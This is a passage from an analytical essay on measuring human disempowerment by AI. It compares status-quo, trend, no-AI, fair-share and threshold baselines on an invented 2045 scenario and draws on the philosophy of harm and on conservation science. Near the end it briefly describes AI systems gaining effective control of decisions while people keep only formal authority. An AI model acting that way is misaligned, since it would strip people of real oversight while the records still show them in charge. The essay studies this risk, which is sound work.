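The drawback of a fixed threshold is that it ignores any loss of influence that leaves people above it. If people's influence fell from 1,000 units to 21, a threshold of 20 would not count them as disempowered. This is a serious weakness for judging gradual disempowerment, in which people may stay comfortable while losing most of their influence. A government or company could also take away nearly all of people's influence while keeping them above the threshold.

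A fixed threshold counts people as disempowered even if their lack of influence has nothing to do with AI. If the threshold were a real chance to vote out the government, everyone who already lives in a closed autocracy would fall below it. Suppose 3 billion people are below the threshold in 2040. To estimate how many of them are there because of AI, an assessor has to compare that number with today's or with what it would have been without AI.

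The choice of threshold also needs a justification. A threshold based on basic needs is fairly easy to check, but people who are well fed and have no say would not count as disempowered. A threshold based on influence becomes a fair-share baseline if it is set at the amount people are owed, or a status quo baseline if it is set close to what they have now.

The point of no return is a better choice because it depends on what people could recover from. But using it requires defining recovery. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* requires only that people regain meaningful influence, not that they rebuild today's institutions, so someone still has to decide how much influence is meaningful. Its definition also refers to *losing* and *restoring* influence, which assumes that humanity once had it.

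Nobody knows where the point of no return is, and people might find out only by crossing it. A cautious assessor would therefore set the threshold well above the best estimate of that point. The size of that margin depends partly on how much of their present influence people are willing to give up, so choosing it requires comparing the threshold with the influence they have today.

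## One scenario judged by every baseline

The scenario takes place in 2045 and follows four people. All its numbers are invented for illustration. Each person has an influence score from 0, for someone who can affect nothing they care about, to 100, for someone who nearly always gets the outcome they want. The score measures a person's level of influence, not their share of the total.

"Today" means 2026, and the no-AI world is one where nobody ever built AI. The fair share is 20 for each person, on the view that people are owed equal influence.

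| Person | Today | Trend | No-AI world | Fair share | AI scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried worker in a rich democracy | 30 | 20 | 26 | 20 | 24 |
| Smallholder in a poor autocracy | 4 | 8 | 7 | 20 | 6 |
| Owner of a large fortune | 90 | 95 | 92 | 20 | 70 |
| Citizen of a country that would decline without AI | 20 | 22 | 12 | 20 | 16 |

Each person's shortfall is the baseline minus their score in the AI scenario. A negative shortfall means they have more influence than the baseline. The last column uses a threshold of 10.

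| Person | Status quo | Trend | No-AI | Fair share | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | 6 | −4 | 2 | −4 | −14 |
| Smallholder | −2 | 2 | 1 | 14 | 4 |
| Owner | 20 | 25 | 22 | −50 | −60 |
| Citizen | 4 | 6 | −4 | 4 | −6 |

The five columns produce five different lists of disempowered people:

- Status quo: the worker, the owner and the citizen.
- Trend: the smallholder, the owner and the citizen.
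- No-AI: the worker, the smallholder and the owner.
- Fair share: the smallholder and the citizen.
- Threshold: the smallholder alone.

Each person appears on between two and four of the five lists. The smallholder appears on the most, despite being the only person who has gained influence since 2026.

### Why the trend and no-AI figures differ

The trend baseline includes the effects AI already had by 2026. Suppose the worker had been losing about half a point a year, partly because employers were automating office work with AI. Extending that decline to 2045 gives 20. Without AI, the decline would have been slower, and the worker would have 26. The smallholder and the owner had both been gaining, partly because the smallholder used AI to forecast crop prices and the owner held shares in AI companies. Their no-AI figures are therefore slightly lower than their trend figures.

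The citizen's figures differ because the cost of care in their ageing country would have weakened elected government from the 2030s. The citizen's influence was still rising slowly in 2026, so the trend line continues up to 22 and misses this decline. The no-AI baseline includes it, so it is only 12. AI has taken over much of the care work, so the citizen has lost 4 points since 2026 instead of 8. As Bull and colleagues point out about conservation, slowing a decline can be a good result even if the decline continues.

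### Humanity's share of decisions

The same scenario can also be judged for humanity as a whole, using the share of major decisions that people make. That share is 95 per cent today. It would be 85 per cent in 2045 if the trend continued, and 100 per cent in a world without AI. In the AI scenario it is 50 per cent, so humanity is disempowered relative to all three baselines, by 45, 35 and 50 percentage points.

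Under the fair-share baseline, people are disempowered only if AI systems are owed less than half of the decisions. If AI systems are owed nothing, humanity's fair share is 100 per cent and people are 50 points short of it. If AI systems are owed 60 per cent, humanity's fair share is 40 per cent and people are 10 points above it.

A result for humanity is also a poor guide to how any one person has fared. Humanity's share has almost halved since 2026, but the smallholder has gained 2 points, because the smallholder never had much part in the decisions that AI systems took over.

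### Small changes that reverse the verdicts

If the assessor dates "the present" to 2000 instead of 2026, the status quo verdict reverses. The smallholder had 7 points in 2000, before a coup in 2015 reduced this to about 2. The smallholder's 6 points in 2045 are a gain of 2 compared with 2026 but a loss of 1 compared with 2000.

Moving the start of the trend to 2000 has the opposite effect. The trend figure of 8 comes from the recovery after the coup, but a line drawn from 7 points in 2000 to 4 in 2026 falls to about 2 by 2045. The smallholder has gained about 4 points against that line. An assessor who starts from 2000 in both cases would therefore reverse both verdicts, in opposite directions.

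The worker's no-AI verdict is just as easy to reverse. If "without AI" means that developers halted new work in 2026, not that they never built AI, the worker would have 23 points in 2045, and the actual 24 is a gain of 1 instead of a loss of 2. Both results can hold because the AI that already existed in 2026 lowers the worker's total by 3 points by 2045, as employers keep adopting it, and later AI adds 1 point back.

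A measurement error of 3 points in a gap could reverse four of the 16 comparisons with a baseline, and three of those four concern the smallholder. People with little influence have small scores, so a change that matters a great deal to them can be smaller than the error. For example, the smallholder's 2-point gain since 2026 is a 50% increase but is still smaller than the 3-point error.

The threshold verdicts are steadier. The smallholder remains the only person below the threshold when it is set anywhere between 7 and 16. At 20, the citizen is also below it, which matches the fair-share result. At 25, the worker is below it too.

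### Choosing a baseline for a purpose

One way to deal with these disagreements is to choose the baseline according to what the verdict is for.

For early warning, the assessor needs a baseline that is quick to apply and shows slow losses. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* warns that small decreases in human control may go unnoticed until people have already given up their authority. It suggests detecting them with methods similar to time-series forecasting, or with longitudinal studies, which follow the same subjects for years. The worker's loss of 6 points over 19 years is only about a third of a point a year, but comparing each result with 2026 would show it building up. A trend baseline would miss this loss but pick up the citizen's departure from a rising trend. Using both baselines would produce some false alarms, such as blaming AI for the citizen's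 loss, but an alarm only has to prompt an investigation.

Compensation usually requires a counterfactual. Perry cites Lord Blackburn's rule, from a British case in 1880, that damages should put injured people in the position they would have been in if nobody had wronged them. Perry thinks harm itself depends on how someone's condition compares with their past. Suppose an arsonist burns down a house that lightning would have burned down moments later. The arsonist has harmed the owner, but courts have generally awarded nothing for the house, or compensated the owner only for those few moments. Perry is not fully satisfied with any justification for this rule, and accepts that restoring people to their earlier position would also be a coherent aim.

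By the usual rule, the citizen has no claim for the 4 points lost since 2026, because without AI the loss would have been 8. But the world without AI is the appropriate comparison only if the wrong to be compensated was building AI. *Compensation for Historic Injustice* (Miller 2024) raises a similar problem about colonialism, where the comparison could be with a world in which the colonisers never arrived or one in which they dealt with the inhabitants on fair terms. Suppose employers wronged the worker by introducing AI without the negotiations they had promised, and the worker would now have 28 points if those negotiations had taken place. The loss to compensate is then 4 points instead of 2.

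Miller also asks whether compensation should depend on how victims respond. Victims would then be owed the difference between what they would have had without the wrong and what they would have now if they had responded with reasonable prudence. If the worker could have reached 26 points by retraining, the employers would owe 2 points instead of 4. If the worker had made exceptional efforts, and reasonable prudence would have left them with 22, the employers would owe 6. Miller urges caution in applying this to historic injustices, partly because the wrong may have destroyed a group's ability to act together. Workers whose union collapsed when they lost their jobs might have lost that ability.

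Courts also make exceptions to the counterfactual rule. In the 1927 case of the two fires, the court said the defendant would owe nothing if the other fire had a natural cause, but could be liable for the whole loss if someone else had wrongfully started it. By this reasoning, an AI company that wrongfully reduced the worker's influence could not avoid paying by showing that a second company had wrongfully done the same.

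It is also unclear whether lucky benefits should offset a harm. Perry discusses a taxi driver who negligently breaks a passenger's leg, causing the passenger to miss a flight that then crashes. Perry thinks the driver should still pay, because the benefit was too much of a coincidence, but admits that one could reasonably disagree. An employer who unlawfully replaced the worker with AI would similarly struggle to deduct from what it owes the influence the worker gained by happening to win a council seat while unemployed.

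Judging whether influence is distributed justly requires the fair-share baseline, and Miller explains why this is separate from compensation. Well-off people can have valid claims to compensation. If a rival used AI to forge contracts and take the owner's companies, the owner would have a claim despite still having 70 points. People whose standard of living is too low for a decent life have a different kind of claim, against everyone able to help, including those who did not cause the problem. If the same is true of influence, the smallholder's claim does not depend on showing that AI caused the shortfall.

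The tables don't show whether people could take their influence back, which is the important question for preventing irreversible loss. Suppose that in one version of 2045 elected assemblies can overrule any AI system within a year, and in another they have no realistic way to do so. People could make 50 per cent of major decisions in both. Neither version need count as permanent disempowerment yet, since people may still have meaningful influence, but in the second they might be unable to undo any further loss. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also warns that people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence. If ministers signed whatever AI systems drafted, official records might still show people making 95 per cent of decisions.

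Blame depends on what a particular agent could have done instead. Suppose one company supplied all the care systems in the citizen's country. The citizen has 16 points with them and would have 12 without them. But the company could have let local councils control the systems at no extra cost, which would have left the citizen with 20. The company therefore left the citizen 4 points better off than if it had supplied nothing, but 4 points worse off than if it had given the councils control.

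### Norcross and Eggleston on harm

The philosopher Alastair Norcross invented a more extreme case of this kind, which Eggleston (2025) examines in detail in *Some Acts Really Harm*. A machine is about to cause a victim excruciating pain. A visitor can press one of 100 buttons, numbered 0 to 99, and presses button 99, which reduces the pain very slightly. Button 98 would have reduced it a little more, and so on down to button 0, which would have prevented it completely.

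If the visitor had done nothing, the victim would have suffered slightly more, so a comparison with doing nothing implies that the visitor benefited the victim. Norcross rejects this because the visitor could just as easily have prevented all the pain. In *Morality by Degrees* (2020), Norcross argues that there are no basic moral facts of the form "this act harmed this person". In Norcross's view, an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than "the appropriate alternative" would have, and the conversation helps determine which alternative that is.

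Norcross gives the example of a father whose will leaves his child half of his estate. Without a will, the child would have inherited all of it. The claim that the will harmed the child may be true in a conversation about the child's plans for the whole estate, and the claim that it benefited the child may be true in a conversation about how the child treated the father so badly as to deserve nothing. Similarly, "AI disempowered the citizen" could be true in a discussion of how much say people had in 2026, and false in a discussion of what ageing would have done to the country.

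Eggleston objects that this makes ordinary statements very strange. Someone could truthfully call an act harmful on Monday and truthfully deny it on Tuesday without learning anything new about the act or its effects. Competent speakers know that "here" refers to different places in different conversations, but they don't think "harm" works like that. To tell whether a claim of harm was true, an assessor would need to know about the conversation as well as the act and its consequences.

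Eggleston instead defends two fixed baselines, without choosing between them: what would have happened if the agent had been inactive, and what would have happened if the agent had been absent. By both, pressing button 99 benefited the victim. Eggleston accepts this verdict, but adds that only a monster would have chosen that button, and that an act can benefit someone without reflecting well on the person who did it.

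To support this, Eggleston reverses the case. Vincent is about to enjoy extreme pleasure, and Angela presses a button that reduces it slightly. She could have removed all of it, but she still seems to have harmed him. In another variation, Eggleston adds 11 buttons to the original machine, most of which would cause more pain than doing nothing would. If these extra buttons turned pressing 99 from a harm into a benefit, the verdict would depend too heavily on which buttons were available.

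Norcross (2025), in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, replies that they would make no difference. In almost any conversation, button 0 would remain the appropriate alternative, because pressing it is easy and prevents all the suffering. Norcross points out that people once thought standards of politeness were universal, but now widely accept that they vary with context. If the visitor benefited the victim but deserves no credit for it, Norcross sees no moral use for the fact that it was a benefit.

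Norcross's best objection is that Eggleston's two comparisons can conflict. Suppose another person nearby would have pressed button 0, but left when they saw the visitor at the controls. Pressing 99 was a benefit compared with the visitor being there and doing nothing, because the victim would then have suffered slightly more. But it was a harm compared with the visitor being absent, because the other person would then have prevented all the pain.

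The same could happen with AI. Suppose the company's arrival in the citizen's country drove out a more careful supplier, whose systems would have left the citizen with 20 points. If the company had arrived but supplied nothing, the citizen would have 12. The citizen's actual 16 is a gain of 4 compared with the company arriving and supplying nothing, but a loss of 4 compared with its never arriving. So even a rule that always compares an agent's conduct with its doing nothing has to specify whether the agent is still present in that comparison.

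### Reporting several baselines together

Contextualism and matching baselines to purposes both require somebody to decide which alternative is appropriate, a difficulty that Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) explains in *From Contextualism to Contrastivism in Moral Theory*. A speaker's purpose cannot settle the choice, because one speaker can have several conflicting purposes, and some purposes are bad. Mentioning an alternative doesn't make it appropriate either. A defence lawyer cannot turn a triple murder into a good deed by pointing out that the client could have killed five people.

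Sinnott-Armstrong proposes stating the comparison every time and taking no position on which comparison is relevant. If a rescuer saves nine of the ten people in a burning building, that is good compared with saving eight and bad compared with saving ten. Nobody has to decide whether the rescue was good without qualification. An assessor could likewise report that the worker has 6 points fewer than in 2026, 4 more than the trend, and 2 fewer than in a world without AI. People who disagree about which baseline matters could still accept all three statements.

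An obvious objection is that judging by every baseline doesn't tell anyone what to do. Someone deciding whether to donate $1,000 may not be helped by hearing that it is better than donating $100 and worse than donating $10,000. Sinnott-Armstrong replies that such answers still show how an act compares with the alternatives, and so how strongly to praise or criticise it. That may be enough for a body that monitors influence, but a court cannot award four different sums for the same loss, so it has to choose one baseline and give reasons for the choice.

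Conservationists already publish results for several baselines. *Reference state and benchmark concepts for better biodiversity conservation in contemporary ecosystems* describes a 2019 global assessment by IPBES, an intergovernmental body on biodiversity. The assessment estimated that ecosystems had declined by 47 per cent compared with prehistory, and found that habitat integrity was 30 per cent lower than it would be without human impact and that 680 vertebrate species had become extinct since 1500. The Living Planet Index, which tracks vertebrate populations, starts from 1970. These figures measure different things, so they can't show how much the choice of baseline alone matters. A report on influence should use the same measure for every baseline, as the 2045 tables do.

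Separate measures can also rank the same cases differently. *Testing a global standard for quantifying species recovery and assessing conservation impact* found that some species at lower risk of extinction were further from recovery than species at higher risk. Similarly, the owner has lost the most since 2026 but is far above the threshold, while the smallholder has gained influence and is still below it.

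Reporting several baselines lets readers quote only the one that suits them. A monitoring body can limit this by fixing its dates, trend window and definition of "without AI" before it measures anything, and by publishing all the results together.

### The policies each baseline would favour

A government that used only one of these standards in 2045 would have different priorities depending on which it chose.

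| Standard | Main policy |
|---|---|
| Status quo | Restore the influence that the worker, owner and citizen had in 2026 |
| Trend | Make up the gains that the smallholder, owner and citizen could have expected, and let the worker's decline continue |
| No-AI | Restrict or tax the uses of AI that cost the worker, smallholder and owner influence, but keep the care systems |
| Fair share | Move influence from the owner to the smallholder and citizen |
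| Threshold | Raise the smallholder to 10 points |

These policies conflict most over the owner. Suppose the government taxes large fortunes enough to reduce the owner's score from 70 to 40 and spends the money on the smallholder and the citizen. The owner would still have twice the fair share. Under the status quo baseline, however, the owner's loss would grow from 20 points to 50, and the tax would count as further disempowerment.

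Banning AI would be a poor way to apply the no-AI baseline. In the citizen's country, a ban would remove the care systems, which could push the citizen from 16 points towards 12. The worker still would not get the 26 points of a world that never had AI, because employers have already reorganised their offices.

Helping the smallholder is easier to defend. Secure land rights and a farmers' association that the regime cannot dissolve might raise the smallholder from 6 points to 10. That would meet the threshold and exceed both the trend and no-AI baselines, but it would still be 10 points short of a fair share.
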